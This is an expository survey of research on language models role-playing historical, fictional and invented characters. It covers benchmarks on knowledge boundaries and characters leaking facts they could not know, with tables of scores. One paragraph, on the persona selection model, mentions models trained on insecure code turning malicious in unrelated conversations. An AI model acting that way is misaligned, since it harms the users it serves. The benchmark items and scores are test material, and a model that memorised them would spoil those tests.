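# Role-play tests of language models in historical, fictional and alien settings

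## What these tests are and what they try to measure

In a role-play test, researchers place a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in a setting far from its usual one and study what it writes. The setting can be a past century, a novel, or a world with invented rules. Researchers want to learn whether the model can limit itself to what its character could know, plan when the usual rules don't apply, and keep its character consistent from one reply to the next.

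In a simple test of this kind, a researcher tells a model that it is Charles Darwin in 1882, the year he died, and asks it what DNA is. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with an example in which the model, playing Darwin, says he knows nothing about DNA. In a short paragraph of instructions, the researchers place the model in Victorian England and tell it to write like a cautious naturalist. They list what Darwin knows well, such as geology and natural selection, and what he does not know: Mendelian genetics, DNA, molecular biology and any science after 1882. They also forbid the model to mention that it is an AI.

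Every such test has five parts: a setting, a persona, a question or task, an answer that counts as right, and a scorer. The setting is the time, place or world the researcher tells the model it is in, including any rules that hold there. The persona is the character the model speaks or acts as, here Darwin. In the Darwin test, the right answer is a puzzled reply from a man who has never met the term, so a reply that correctly explains the double helix fails. The scorer may be a human reader, a program that searches for telltale words, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's replies.

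El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues (2025) built thousands of short role-play tests for *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models*. In one, the persona is Ilya Petrov, a reclusive Orthodox monk in a remote Russian monastery in 1125, and a visitor asks him who directed the film *Inception*. Almost any reply a baffled monk might give is acceptable, but a reply fails if it contains knowledge from outside his world. Simple keyword checks score the replies. Other tests have less obvious answers, such as whether a wandering elf swordsmith would take a job at the royal armory. For these, the researchers had anonymous volunteers vote yes or no, and kept a question only if more than 70% of them gave the same answer.

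Deciding which answers are right can also take historical judgement. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, sixteen years before the date of the Darwin setting, so a rule that excluded only later science would allow Darwin to know about them. Sturgeon and colleagues still put Mendelian genetics on Darwin's list of unknowns, which is reasonable because hardly any naturalist took notice of Mendel until 1900. The knowledge boundary, the line between what a character could and could not know, therefore depends on the person as well as the date. The Darwin prompt also states that Darwin has never heard of DNA, so a model can pass the DNA question by following that one line. The test would be harder if the prompt gave only a name and a year, because the model would have to work out the boundary for itself.

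### Historical, fictional and alien settings

The three kinds of setting differ mainly in where the right answers come from. In a historical setting, they come from the record of the period. The model has usually read a lot about that period, but most of the difficulty arises because it has also read about what happened afterwards.

In a fictional setting, the source text determines which claims count as true. Sturgeon and colleagues included ten fictional personas as controls, among them Gandalf, Sherlock Holmes and the computer HAL 9000. For the robot C-3PO, they counted the claim that the Force binds the galaxy together as true. A model may well have been trained on the whole story, including the ending, while the character has lived through only half of it.

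An alien setting has rules that the researcher made up, such as a planet with its own physics or a puzzle in which every action has a nonsense name. Right answers follow only from those rules, and knowledge of the real world can mislead. The categories overlap. The elf swordsmith belongs to fantasy, but El Boudouri and colleagues generated him for their tests, so a model can't have learned about him from a novel.

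In any of these settings, a researcher may test knowledge, planning or persona consistency. A knowledge test checks which facts the model includes in a reply and which it leaves out. A planning test requires the model to choose actions that reach a goal under the rules of the setting. A persona consistency test checks whether the model keeps the character's name, history, beliefs and manner the same. As a basic consistency check, Sturgeon and colleagues asked each persona five fixed questions (name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person in its life) and collected five replies to each.

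Researchers use unfamiliar settings mainly because a correct answer to a familiar question does not show whether the model reasoned or recalled the answer from its training text. They call what a model can recall from training its parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Knowledge in the prompt is whatever the researcher has written into the text that the model is currently reading. For example, someone can change one detail of a famous riddle so that the famous answer becomes wrong, and the model then has to work from the prompt to have a chance of solving it. An alien setting applies the same change to a whole world. The prompt gives the rules, or the model has to discover them, and parametric knowledge does not contain the solution.

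Researchers also want to see whether a model can hold back what it knows. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, but *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing research, notes that helpfulness can be a fault in role-play. For example, a more helpful model is worse at playing the user's enemy. The monk presents a milder form of the same difficulty, because a model playing him should respond as if it had never heard of films, even though a good assistant would name the director of *Inception*.

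### How a researcher imposes a persona

Researchers usually assign the role with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that chatbot users normally don't see. The Darwin paragraph is an example. Researchers only have to write the prompt, and they can change the character from Darwin to Marie Curie by replacing the text.

Examples in the prompt work less directly. The researcher gives the model a series of sample questions and answers, and the model continues the pattern. Sturgeon and colleagues used up to 32 such pairs per persona, each giving a biographical fact in the first person. They never named the person, so the model had to infer the identity from the facts.

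Fine-tuning changes the model itself through additional training. For each of their fifteen historical personas, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model on 300 questions with in-character answers. Every persona got the same questions, most of which had nothing to do with science or history. For example, when asked for a smell that takes him back somewhere, Darwin describes the damp vegetation of the Brazilian forest. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the answers, and the researchers regenerated any that broke character.

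They also tried a longer procedure called Open Character Training, which starts from a short "constitution" describing the character's voice and worldview. A second model writes replies that follow the constitution, and training pushes the model being trained towards those replies and away from its own out-of-character ones. A last round of training uses self-descriptions that a model has written in character.

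Chen and colleagues sort all such methods by whether they change the model's parameters. In practice, researchers combine the two kinds. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the persona's system prompt when they tested their fine-tuned models, so their comparison shows the effect of adding fine-tuning to prompting. They set out to measure how deeply each method instills the persona.

Personas also vary in how detailed they are. Chen and colleagues distinguish broad types, which may be little more than an age, a sex and a city, from specific characters with a past, relationships and states of mind. Ten of the fifteen historical personas in the Darwin experiments are famous individuals, and the other five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist or a 1930s radio engineer. The types help to separate the worldview of a period from the quirks of one person's biography.

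### Is everything a model says role-play?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a dialogue model is playing a part whenever it speaks. On this view, the Darwin test replaces one part with another, because the model has no normal state in which it speaks for itself.

Their argument starts from what a language model computes. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1 \ldots w_n$, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To make a chatbot, a developer puts a short script before the conversation, containing a description of a helpful assistant and perhaps some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is whatever a person who fits the description would say next. On this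 view, the assistant and Darwin are both roles, and changing the script is enough to switch between them.

Shanahan and colleagues add that the model resembles an improviser more than an actor who has studied the role in advance. In their example of twenty questions, a model that agrees to "think of an object" doesn't pick one, but gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player asks for the final reveal again, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. They describe the model as maintaining a "superposition of simulacra", a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. Each reply in a test is therefore one sample from a distribution, and a second sample may portray Darwin slightly differently.

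The role-play view also offers an account of errors. If a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and it has no access to the internet or the date, it might say that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as role-playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. The model is, in effect, in a historical setting that nobody chose. A line in the prompt about the 2022 final would supply the missing fact without changing the knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

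One objection draws on the philosopher David Chalmers, who in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. A quasi-belief is, roughly, a belief that is useful to attribute to a system to explain and predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Berger and Dung (2026) spell out the consequence in *Mask or Mind?*. A human actor eventually leaves the stage, but if a model never drops a character and does what that character would do in every situation, then calling its behaviour a performance predicts nothing extra, and one may as well grant that the model has the character's quasi-beliefs. Berger and Dung acknowledge that how persistent the character must be is an open question. The objection seems much stronger for the default assistant, which is present in nearly every conversation, than for a character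 such as Darwin, who disappears when the researcher deletes a paragraph from the prompt.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have learned only to predict text. They said it was unclear whether the picture still held after fine-tuning, and commercial chatbots are heavily fine-tuned. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) address these later models in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on the AI company Anthropic's alignment blog. They argue that a model learns to simulate a vast range of personas during pre-training, the long first phase of text prediction. Post-training, the phase that turns the model into a product, then selects and refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant.

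The formal statement in their post treats post-training as a kind of evidence. Before it begins, the model has many hypotheses $h$ about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each training example pairs an input $x$ with an approved reply $y$, and hypotheses that predicted the reply gain weight:

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

The result is still a distribution, so what the model reads during a conversation can shift it further, including toward Darwin. Marks and colleagues do not claim that a model always stays in character, that it simulates the Assistant perfectly, or that the Assistant persona accounts for everything the model does. They also consider layered cases, in which one persona plays another. In a Darwin test, the Assistant might be doing an impression of Darwin, and its eagerness to explain things could then appear in the answers.

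The sharpest criticism came from a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, who argued that the post's theory would have seemed to fit the evidence whichever way it came out. For example, the post cites the finding that models trained to write insecure code can turn malicious in unrelated conversations, supposedly because malicious people write such code. The commenter pointed out that careless people write most insecure code, so the theory could have explained the result equally well if the models had stayed benign. A defender of the post replied that the training examples looked malicious rather than sloppy. The commenter was not persuaded and, reasonably, wanted predictions recorded before the experiment. Berger and Dung similarly complain that it is often unclear what role-play explanations predict.

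### Capability and performance

What a model does under the conditions of one test (its performance) can differ from what it can do under suitable conditions (its capability). Marks and colleagues illustrate this with programming. Base models can write high-quality code, but they often write worse code because much of the world's code is mediocre and good code is not always the most probable continuation.

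Role-play widens the gap between what a model can do and what it does, since a persona can be a reason to do badly. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The reader cannot tell from the line alone whether the author made the character wrong on purpose or did not know the right answer. Similarly, a model playing Darwin may say that habits acquired in life can pass to offspring. Darwin believed this, so the reply portrays him accurately and is not evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge of biology. To find out what the model can recall about heredity, the researcher has to ask again without the persona.

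## Whether a character stays within what it could know

Character hallucination occurs when a role-playing model shows knowledge its character could not have or contradicts who the character is. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term, with the example of an ancient Roman who is asked about Python and starts to code. The prompt need not supply the forbidden knowledge, because it is already in the model's parameters. Keeping that knowledge out of the reply is a different task from ignoring a hidden fact that the researcher has written into the prompt.

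### Characters at one moment in a novel

A character from ancient Rome clearly couldn't know about Python, which was created about two thousand years later. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made the task harder by having the model play a character at one point in a story whose later events the model knows. It includes 10,895 generated interview questions for 14 characters from the Harry Potter, Lord of the Rings, Twilight and Hunger Games novels. Each question is put to a character at a particular point in the story, such as Hermione at Christmas in her first year at Hogwarts.

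Some questions ask about the character's future, such as when first-year Harry is asked who his wife is. Others ask whether the character saw a past event. Ron was there when Harry received the Invisibility Cloak that Christmas but Hermione was away, so the two should answer differently even on the same date. The rest test general knowledge of the story so far, and some of these contain a false premise. For example, if an interviewer asks Harry how he became a Slytherin, he should reply that he is in Gryffindor. A model that always says it doesn't know would therefore fail much of the test.

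An LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, marked each reply 0 or 1 using a note on what the character should know. On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o passed 90% of those about events the character had witnessed, 74% of those about events the character had missed, and 65.5% of those about general knowledge. It passed only 46% of questions about the future, even though the prompt had explicitly told it not to mention anything later than the character's point in time.

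Ahn and colleagues' remedy splits the work into steps, all run by the same model. A "temporal expert" works out which book and chapter the question refers to, and whether that lies in the character's past or future. If it's in the future, the program adds a hint to the prompt saying that the character should not answer. Otherwise a "spatial expert" checks whether the character was present, and if not, the program adds a hint saying so. GPT-4o's score on future questions rose from 46% to 94.5%, and its score on missed events from 74% to 84%. Its score on witnessed events fell from 90% to 83%, because the experts sometimes misjudged the scene. GPT-4o could evidently place most of the events in the story when prompted to in a separate step, but it didn't use that ability while playing the character.

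When Ahn and colleagues added relevant passages from the books without a cut-off date, GPT-4 Turbo's score on future questions fell from 46.5% to 33.5%. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The benchmark also covers only factual recall, which *ArcANE* (2026) criticises because a character's behaviour changes during a story too.

### Recognising a boundary and respecting it

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) measured two abilities separately: boundary awareness, which is correctly saying that something lies outside the character's knowledge, and boundary compliance, which is leaving it out of the reply.

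The test uses 40 characters, eight each from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Half are real and half fictional, and half are historical and half contemporary. For the temporal boundary, the historical characters answer questions about 30 modern concepts. Shakespeare, for example, might get an awareness question about whether he knows what a smartphone is, to which the right answer is "no". He then gets a compliance question about what he usually does when his smartphone battery dies. Of its five options, only "I cannot answer that question" is right.

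For the cross-universe boundary, the questions concern a contemporary figure from the character's own region. Does Shakespeare know Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*? Who taught her to play chess? The options for the second question include the true answer (Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage), three false ones and the refusal. The benchmark has 680 awareness questions and 1,332 compliance questions, and two native reviewers from each region checked them. Pairing the two answers gives four possible outcomes:

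| | Abstains on the compliance question | Answers the compliance question |
|---|---|---|
| **Says "no" to the awareness question** | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| **Says "yes" to the awareness question** | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

GPT-4o abstained on 18.9% of the compliance questions and failed the rest by answering them. In 72.1% of all cases it answered after correctly saying "no" to the matching awareness question, and in 8.9% it answered after wrongly saying "yes". Nearly nine in ten of its failures therefore followed a correct awareness answer. Its awareness score of 91.3% is calculated on a different base, because one awareness question can pair with several compliance questions.

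| Model | Awareness | Compliance | Compliance gap | Recognition failure | Gap, temporal | Gap, cross-universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% | 8.9% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% | 2.0% | 6.8% | 55.6% |

GPT-5.5 does better than GPT-4o overall, but only because it has nearly solved the temporal questions. On the cross-universe questions, it has a larger gap than GPT-4o between denying knowledge of a person and declining to answer questions about them. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 correctly denied knowing the person in 643 of 732 cases, then answered the question about that person in all 643. They also imply that Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly denied knowing the person in 669 cases and declined to answer in 262 of them.

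The two kinds of question differ in more than the boundary, though. The smartphone question has no true answer that could leak, since Shakespeare never owned one. The question about Beth Harmon reads like a quiz question, and the model has the answer stored. This probably explains GPT-5.5's results better than the difference in universes does. Some of the labels are also odd. Queen Victoria and Steve Jobs count as a cross-universe pair, even though they lived in the same universe about a century apart. The film boxer Rocky Balboa counts as a historical character, which makes no difference for questions about smartphones but would be wrong for questions about anything invented before the 1970s.

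### Did the model use what it knew?

A wrong answer to a compliance question does not prove that the model drew on forbidden knowledge, because it may have guessed. Han and colleagues therefore asked each cross-universe question again, this time with the model playing the person in question. If the model names Mr. Shaibel when it plays Beth Harmon, it has the fact. They count a verified parametric override when three things hold: the model denied knowing the person ($A$), chose the true fact anyway ($F$), and chose it again when playing that person ($V$). The override rate is

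$$\text{Override} = \frac{N(A \wedge F \wedge V)}{N(A \wedge F)}$$

where $N$ counts cases. GPT-4o's rate is 47/60, or 78.3%. GPT-5.5's is 510/519 (98.3%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash's is 388/388. Asking the questions with no role at all gave similar results, so the facts were available to the models without the change of character.

The formula leaves out every case in which the model picked a false option, which is most of GPT-4o's cases. Of the 571 GPT-4o answers in the cross-universe compliance gap, only 60 were the true fact. Random picks among the four substantive options would have been true about 143 times. The prompt told the model to choose the answer its character would most likely give, and a Shakespeare who didn't know the answer and had to guess might well guess wrong. Verified overrides make up only 8% of GPT-4o's cross-universe gap, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Gemini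 3.5 Flash. The claim that models fail to suppress what they know is therefore well supported for the two newer models but rather weak for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o has the largest overall gap.

Han and colleagues also compared the regions. Averaged over six models (the three above and three smaller open-weight ones), the compliance gap was 56.0% for Spain, 48.6% for the English-speaking world, 45.7% for China, 37.9% for Indonesia and 36.5% for South Korea. A second set of averages in the paper is two or three points higher, with the regions in the same order. Han and colleagues suggest that models know more about well-documented Western figures and so have more to suppress. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why the gap is larger for Spain than for the English-speaking world. The order also varied between models. Qwen3-8B, for example, had its largest gap on the Korean characters.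 With only 16 pairs of characters per region, a few unusual pairs could move these averages a lot, and the paper describes the differences as broad tendencies.

### Two questions in two conversations

Han and colleagues asked the awareness and compliance questions in separate runs, so no single conversation in the main experiment contains both the denial and the leak, although the term "compliance gap" suggests a model that knows the rule and then breaks it. The awareness question allows only "yes" or "no", while the compliance question asks for brief reasoning and then a choice among five options. The compliance question also presupposes that Beth Harmon exists and that somebody taught her.

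GPT-4o's two answers were not very consistent with each other in the cross-universe results. The published figures imply that it abstained in 17 of the 588 cases where it had denied knowing the person (3%), and in 59 of the 144 where it had claimed to know the person (41%). If awareness led to compliance, the first rate would be higher than the second. The 144 cases probably come from fewer than twenty pairs of characters, so the higher rate among them may not mean much, but there is no sign that a correct "no" in one run made a refusal more likely in the other.

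In a follow-up, Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o both questions in the same conversation, starting with the one about awareness. Compliance on the cross-universe questions rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. They caution that the model may simply have stayed consistent with the "no" it had just given. The result resembles one in TimeChara, where a step that raised the question of dates just before the reply removed most of the errors about the future. For anyone building a character, asking about the boundary first seems to work, whatever the reason. The 10.4% therefore measures what GPT-4o did without a reminder, and is a poor estimate of what it can do.

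### Characters asked about events after their death

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, used the year of death as the limit of what a character could know. They told models to play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked who was the US president in each year from 30 years before the figure's death to 30 years after it. A second version asked for a president by number, such as the 41st. Without a role, the models answered every question correctly, so any change in their answers during role-play comes from the role.

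One study scored abstentions and answers separately, because a reply can contain both. Asked about the 46th president, a model playing Marie Curie says she doesn't know and then adds, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden." (Her husband died in 1906.) On questions about events after the character's death, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 18.7% of the time but still supplied an answer in 93.8% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained 9.6% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1-nano less than 3%.

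Llama and Claude abstained gradually more often around the year of the character's death, which suggests that they had no sharp boundary. A model with a sharp boundary in the wrong place would have started to abstain abruptly, but in the wrong year.

Answering was less clearly a mistake. The basic prompt contained the character's name and instructions to play the role and output only the answer, but no instruction to forget later events. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a user might want Marilyn Monroe to discuss current politics. If so, Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano did roughly what they should. (Tests that ask a model to answer as of a date, without a character, avoid this ambiguity.) A stricter prompt included the year of death and an instruction to compare it with the year of the event. With this prompt, Llama abstained on about 94% of questions about events after the character's death, an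 increase of 75.5 percentage points. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered fell by another 6.5 points.

That loss of accuracy is the most surprising result, because playing a role should not change who was president. Even with the basic prompt, Llama's accuracy in role was 92%, and Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano each lost about eight points. Claude lost very little. Accuracy also fell when the characters were six living public figures, so the character being dead can't be the only cause. On yes/no questions about whether an artwork came out in a given year, Gemma fell from 93.0% to 81.8% and Llama from 85.0% to 38.6%. If those questions had roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, 38.6% is worse than chance. Llama may have been answering "no" as a character who had never heard of the work would, in which case part of the loss is good role-play scored as error.

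### What the probes found

Bai and colleagues then used linear probes to look for a cause inside the open-weight models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. A probe could tell the dead from the living almost perfectly when the researchers asked Llama to say something about a person, but its accuracy levelled off at about 85% when they prompted Llama with "You are" followed by the person's name.

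This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model playing Marilyn Monroe may represent her as alive simply because characters in conversation usually are. The next test avoids that problem by using other probes to predict whether a person was alive in a given year. These probes were less accurate the closer the year was to the person's death, both in and out of role. This fits the gradual rise in abstention, because a model that represents the date of someone's death only roughly can't start abstaining at exactly that date.

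For time in general, Bai and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, which looks for weights $W$ that turn activations $A$ into calendar years $Y$:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2$$

The first term penalises errors in the predicted years, and the second penalises large weights, with strength $\lambda$. On questions about presidents, Llama's typical error grew from 2.6 years out of role to 10.8 years in role, and Gemma's grew from 2.2 to 5.4 years. Role-play thus seems to shift dates but largely keep their order, since Llama's rank correlation fell only from 0.996 to 0.974.

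Bai and colleagues argue that this shift causes the loss of accuracy, but their artwork data make that doubtful. In those data, Llama's accuracy fell by more than half, while the probe's error grew only from 7.3 to 7.7 years. They also did not alter the representation of time to see whether the answers would change, so the probes show that the shift and the loss of accuracy occur together under role-play, but not whether one causes the other.

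### How an ignorant character would speak

CHARM treats "I cannot answer that question" as the right answer, but that sounds like a chatbot. Shakespeare would more likely ask who Beth Harmon is. Shao and colleagues trained their characters to show bewilderment, using a small set of "protective scenes" in which someone keeps questioning a character about things beyond its world. The trained characters then professed ignorance of new topics as well. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ERABAL*, trained on harder questions that include a hidden false detail about the character's own life. If a character should show bewilderment, a model that tries to reply as Shakespeare most likely would has some reason to avoid CHARM's stock refusal. That would inflate the compliance gap even if the model revealed nothing Shakespeare couldn't have known.

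A denial can also reveal knowledge the character shouldn't have. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) show GPT-3.5, playing Isaac Newton, denying that Marie Curie was a scientist of his time. The denial is correct, but Newton should not know who she was. A multiple-choice test cannot catch this kind of error, and free replies need a judge, which may be biased. In TimeChara, GPT-4o's score for staying true to the character's personality fell from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7 when the experts made it say more often that it didn't know. Ahn and colleagues noticed that the judge seemed to favour replies that disclosed everything.

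CHARM has a further weakness, which is that every compliance question is forbidden. A model that always refuses would score 100%. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, avoid this with 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. In 2,442 of them the character could know the answer, and in the other 1,944 it should refuse. The overall score is a weighted harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

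$$\text{KBF} = \frac{n_1 + n_2}{n_1/a_1 + n_2/a_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $a_1$ are the number of permitted questions and the accuracy on them, and $n_2$ and $a_2$ are the same for forbidden questions. A very low accuracy on either kind makes the whole score low.

With only a character profile in the prompt, GPT-5 mini recalled 36.4% of the permitted facts and refused 38.2% of the questions about forbidden ones. Adding passages from the novel by ordinary search raised recall to 63.8% but cut refusal to 10.0%. Tang, Zhang and colleagues built a system that labels each fact with the characters who could know it and retrieves only what the current character may use. It recalled 68.1% of the permitted facts and refused 81.2% of the forbidden questions, for an overall score of 73.3. A version without the store of facts would have ranked first on a test with only forbidden questions, since it refused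 93.1% of them, but it recalled only 10.8% of the permitted facts and scored 17.8 overall.

Leaks also occur where the model has nothing to refuse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, studied personas that stand in for survey respondents. They told each persona that it had never heard of a real but obscure item, such as psyllium husk, then had it rate that item and an invented twin with a similar name, "Psyllyer humb", from 1 to 7. In a separate check of two models, personas asked directly never claimed to know the real items. Yet across five versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5, personas rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented twins, and household chemicals with a bad record 0.57 points lower than theirs. These gaps are small, and an invented name may differ from a real one in ways unrelated to stored facts. The study also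 had no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether people who had never heard of psyllium husk would prefer it to Psyllyer humb too.

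## Whether a character uses facts that only the model can see

In the tests so far, the facts the character shouldn't know mostly came from the model's training. In a video game, they are more often in the prompt. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the model, which can read Spanish, has the character reply that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

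The problem arises because the language model receives more information than its character perceives. The game software records who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, then passes this record to the model, which writes one character's lines. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty people have in setting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less. A stealth game or a simulation of how a rumour spreads makes little sense if every character knows every secret.

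### Twin scenes and net use

Zhang built 480 scenes, each with a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In one scene, the character is Mira Sen, a volunteer in a coastal town. The prompt describes her briefly and then gives a record of the scene, in which Alex says that the glove is in the church. A field in the record states that Mira can't hear this. A companion then asks Mira what she has learned about the item and its location. In the twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell.

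The hidden fact in a scene is the target, and the one in its twin is the foil. In the first scene, the target is the glove and the church, and the foil is the broom and the stairwell. Qwen3.5-9B had Mira reply that she heard Alex mention the glove in the church, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly". In the twin scene, she said almost the same about the broom in the stairwell. The reply changed with the hidden fact, so the model must have used it.

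Each reply gets a score of

$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil})$$

where $I$ is 1 if the reply names the object or the place in question, and 0 if it names neither. Net use is the average of $D$ over all replies, in percentage points.

In an invented example, a model gives 20 replies to ten pairs of scenes. Thirteen replies name the fact from their own scene, three name the fact from the twin scene, and four name neither. Net use is 13/20 − 3/20, or 50 percentage points. The subtraction corrects for lucky guesses. A model that ignored the hidden speech and always suggested looking in the church would score +1 in the glove scene and −1 in the broom scene, for an average of zero. Because net use is meaningful only as an average, it can't show whether any one reply drew on the hidden fact.

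A model could also score zero by never telling the companion anything. To rule this out, Zhang ran accessible controls, in which the character can hear the speech, knows the language or has a working translator. Permitted use is the share of replies in these controls that pass on the fact. A good model should have low net use and high permitted use.

Zhang also checked whether the model understood the scene by asking it two questions in separate calls. In the translation probe, the model has to translate the foreign sentence. In the state probe, it sees the same scene and has to say, out of character, whether the character could hear or understand the speech.

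A program scores the replies by searching for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms. It agreed with human annotators about the target in 773 of 782 replies. A reply can count as using the fact even if the character denies understanding it. This seems right, because the companion learns the secret either way. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a test of interactive stories, includes a similar slip in a *Toy Story* scenario. Before Woody has heard of Buzz Lightyear, the narrator writes that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear".

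### Speech the character cannot hear or understand

Study 1 used three characters from a role-playing game and 11 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each with at most 40 billion parameters. In some scenes, people spoke Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, and the record left that language out of its list of the character's languages. In others, they spoke English, but the record said the character couldn't hear them. Net use was 66.7 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72.2 for speech it couldn't hear. Every model scored above 45 points in both conditions. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies hit the target.

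Net use depended heavily on the companion's question. It was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the people had said. When the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, the models still often volunteered the secret, and net use was 52.7 points.

Most of the models had read the scene correctly. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered the state probe correctly in at least 87% of scenes, and net use in those scenes was 68.4 points. The exception, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered that the character understood the speech in all 288 scenes. For unheard speech, Phi-4 was right in only 34% of scenes and Nemotron-3-Nano in 54%, so misreading explains part of their leaks. In some replies, the character claims not to understand the speech but still reveals some of its content: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

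A list of the character's languages leaves the model to infer that the character won't understand Spanish. Stating this with a direct flag lowered net use by 21.6 points, and a plain sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language lowered it by 32.7. Even with the sentence, net use stayed between 39 and 69 points for six models. The wording also affects which barrier seems weaker. When Zhang used flags for both, models used unheard speech 27.1 points more than foreign speech. When the scene description said that the character couldn't hear, and the language barrier was given only as a list of languages, they used unheard speech 20.3 points less. The headline figures of 66.7 and 72.2 therefore don't show that deafness is harder for models to play than ignorance of a language.

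Larger models were not reliably better. Among the Qwen3.5 models, net use for foreign speech rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion. The smallest models probably score low because they make poor use of anything in the scene, not because they separate what the character knows from what the model can see.

### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

Study 2 used simpler scenes with one event each and added actions the character couldn't see and messages it couldn't read. In 96 new scenes with invented characters, the 11 models had a net use of 74.7 points for unheard speech, 72.0 for private messages, 60.6 for hidden actions and 35.6 for foreign speech. The average across the four types was 60.7 points, both overall and in replies where the model had answered the state probe correctly. Models also differed in what they leaked. For example, Mistral-Small-24B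 almost never used foreign speech but repeated unheard speech and private messages in most of its replies.

Zhang gave four of the models two more tests. In the first, four neutral exchanges separated the event from the question, and net use was still between 51 and 71 points. In the second, the character had to choose which of two places to search. Characters chose a place more often when the hidden object had been moved there, by 49 to 63 points depending on the kind of barrier. The secret therefore affected what characters did as well as what they said. Its effect on actions could be harder to notice in a simulation, because a character can walk straight to the hidden object without saying anything suspicious.

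### Proprietary models

Zhang also ran six proprietary models on Study 1, but asked them only what the people had said. On that question, the comparable leaks for the open-weight models were 82 points for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech.

Five of the six models rarely leaked. In the main conditions, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never leaked more than 1.0 point, Claude Opus 5.5 never more than 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never more than 9.0. All five passed on permitted facts about 99% of the time, so they weren't simply refusing to talk. Size alone doesn't explain their success, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked 71.2 points for foreign speech and 78.3 for unheard speech.

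The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked 26.0 points for foreign speech when the record listed the character's languages. It leaked more (35.8 points) with the direct flag, even though the flag should be clearer. These runs used the lowest reasoning setting the model's provider allows. With high reasoning effort, the leak with listed languages fell from 26.0 points to 3.0, and permitted use stayed at 100%. The model could keep the boundary but often failed to at the lowest reasoning setting.

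### The same boundary in a different format

Gemma-4-31B leaked 51 points of unheard speech in Study 1 but at most 4 in Study 2, although the barrier was the same. To find out why, Zhang started with the Study 2 prompts and replaced one part at a time with its Study 1 equivalent. The parts were the system prompt, the character description, the layout of the scene record (the "state layout") and the companion's question. The table shows net use of unheard speech, rounded to whole points.

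| Model | Study 2 prompt | System prompt changed | Description changed | State layout changed | Question changed | All four changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 62 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 10 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 26 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | not run | 0 | 0 | not run | 21 |

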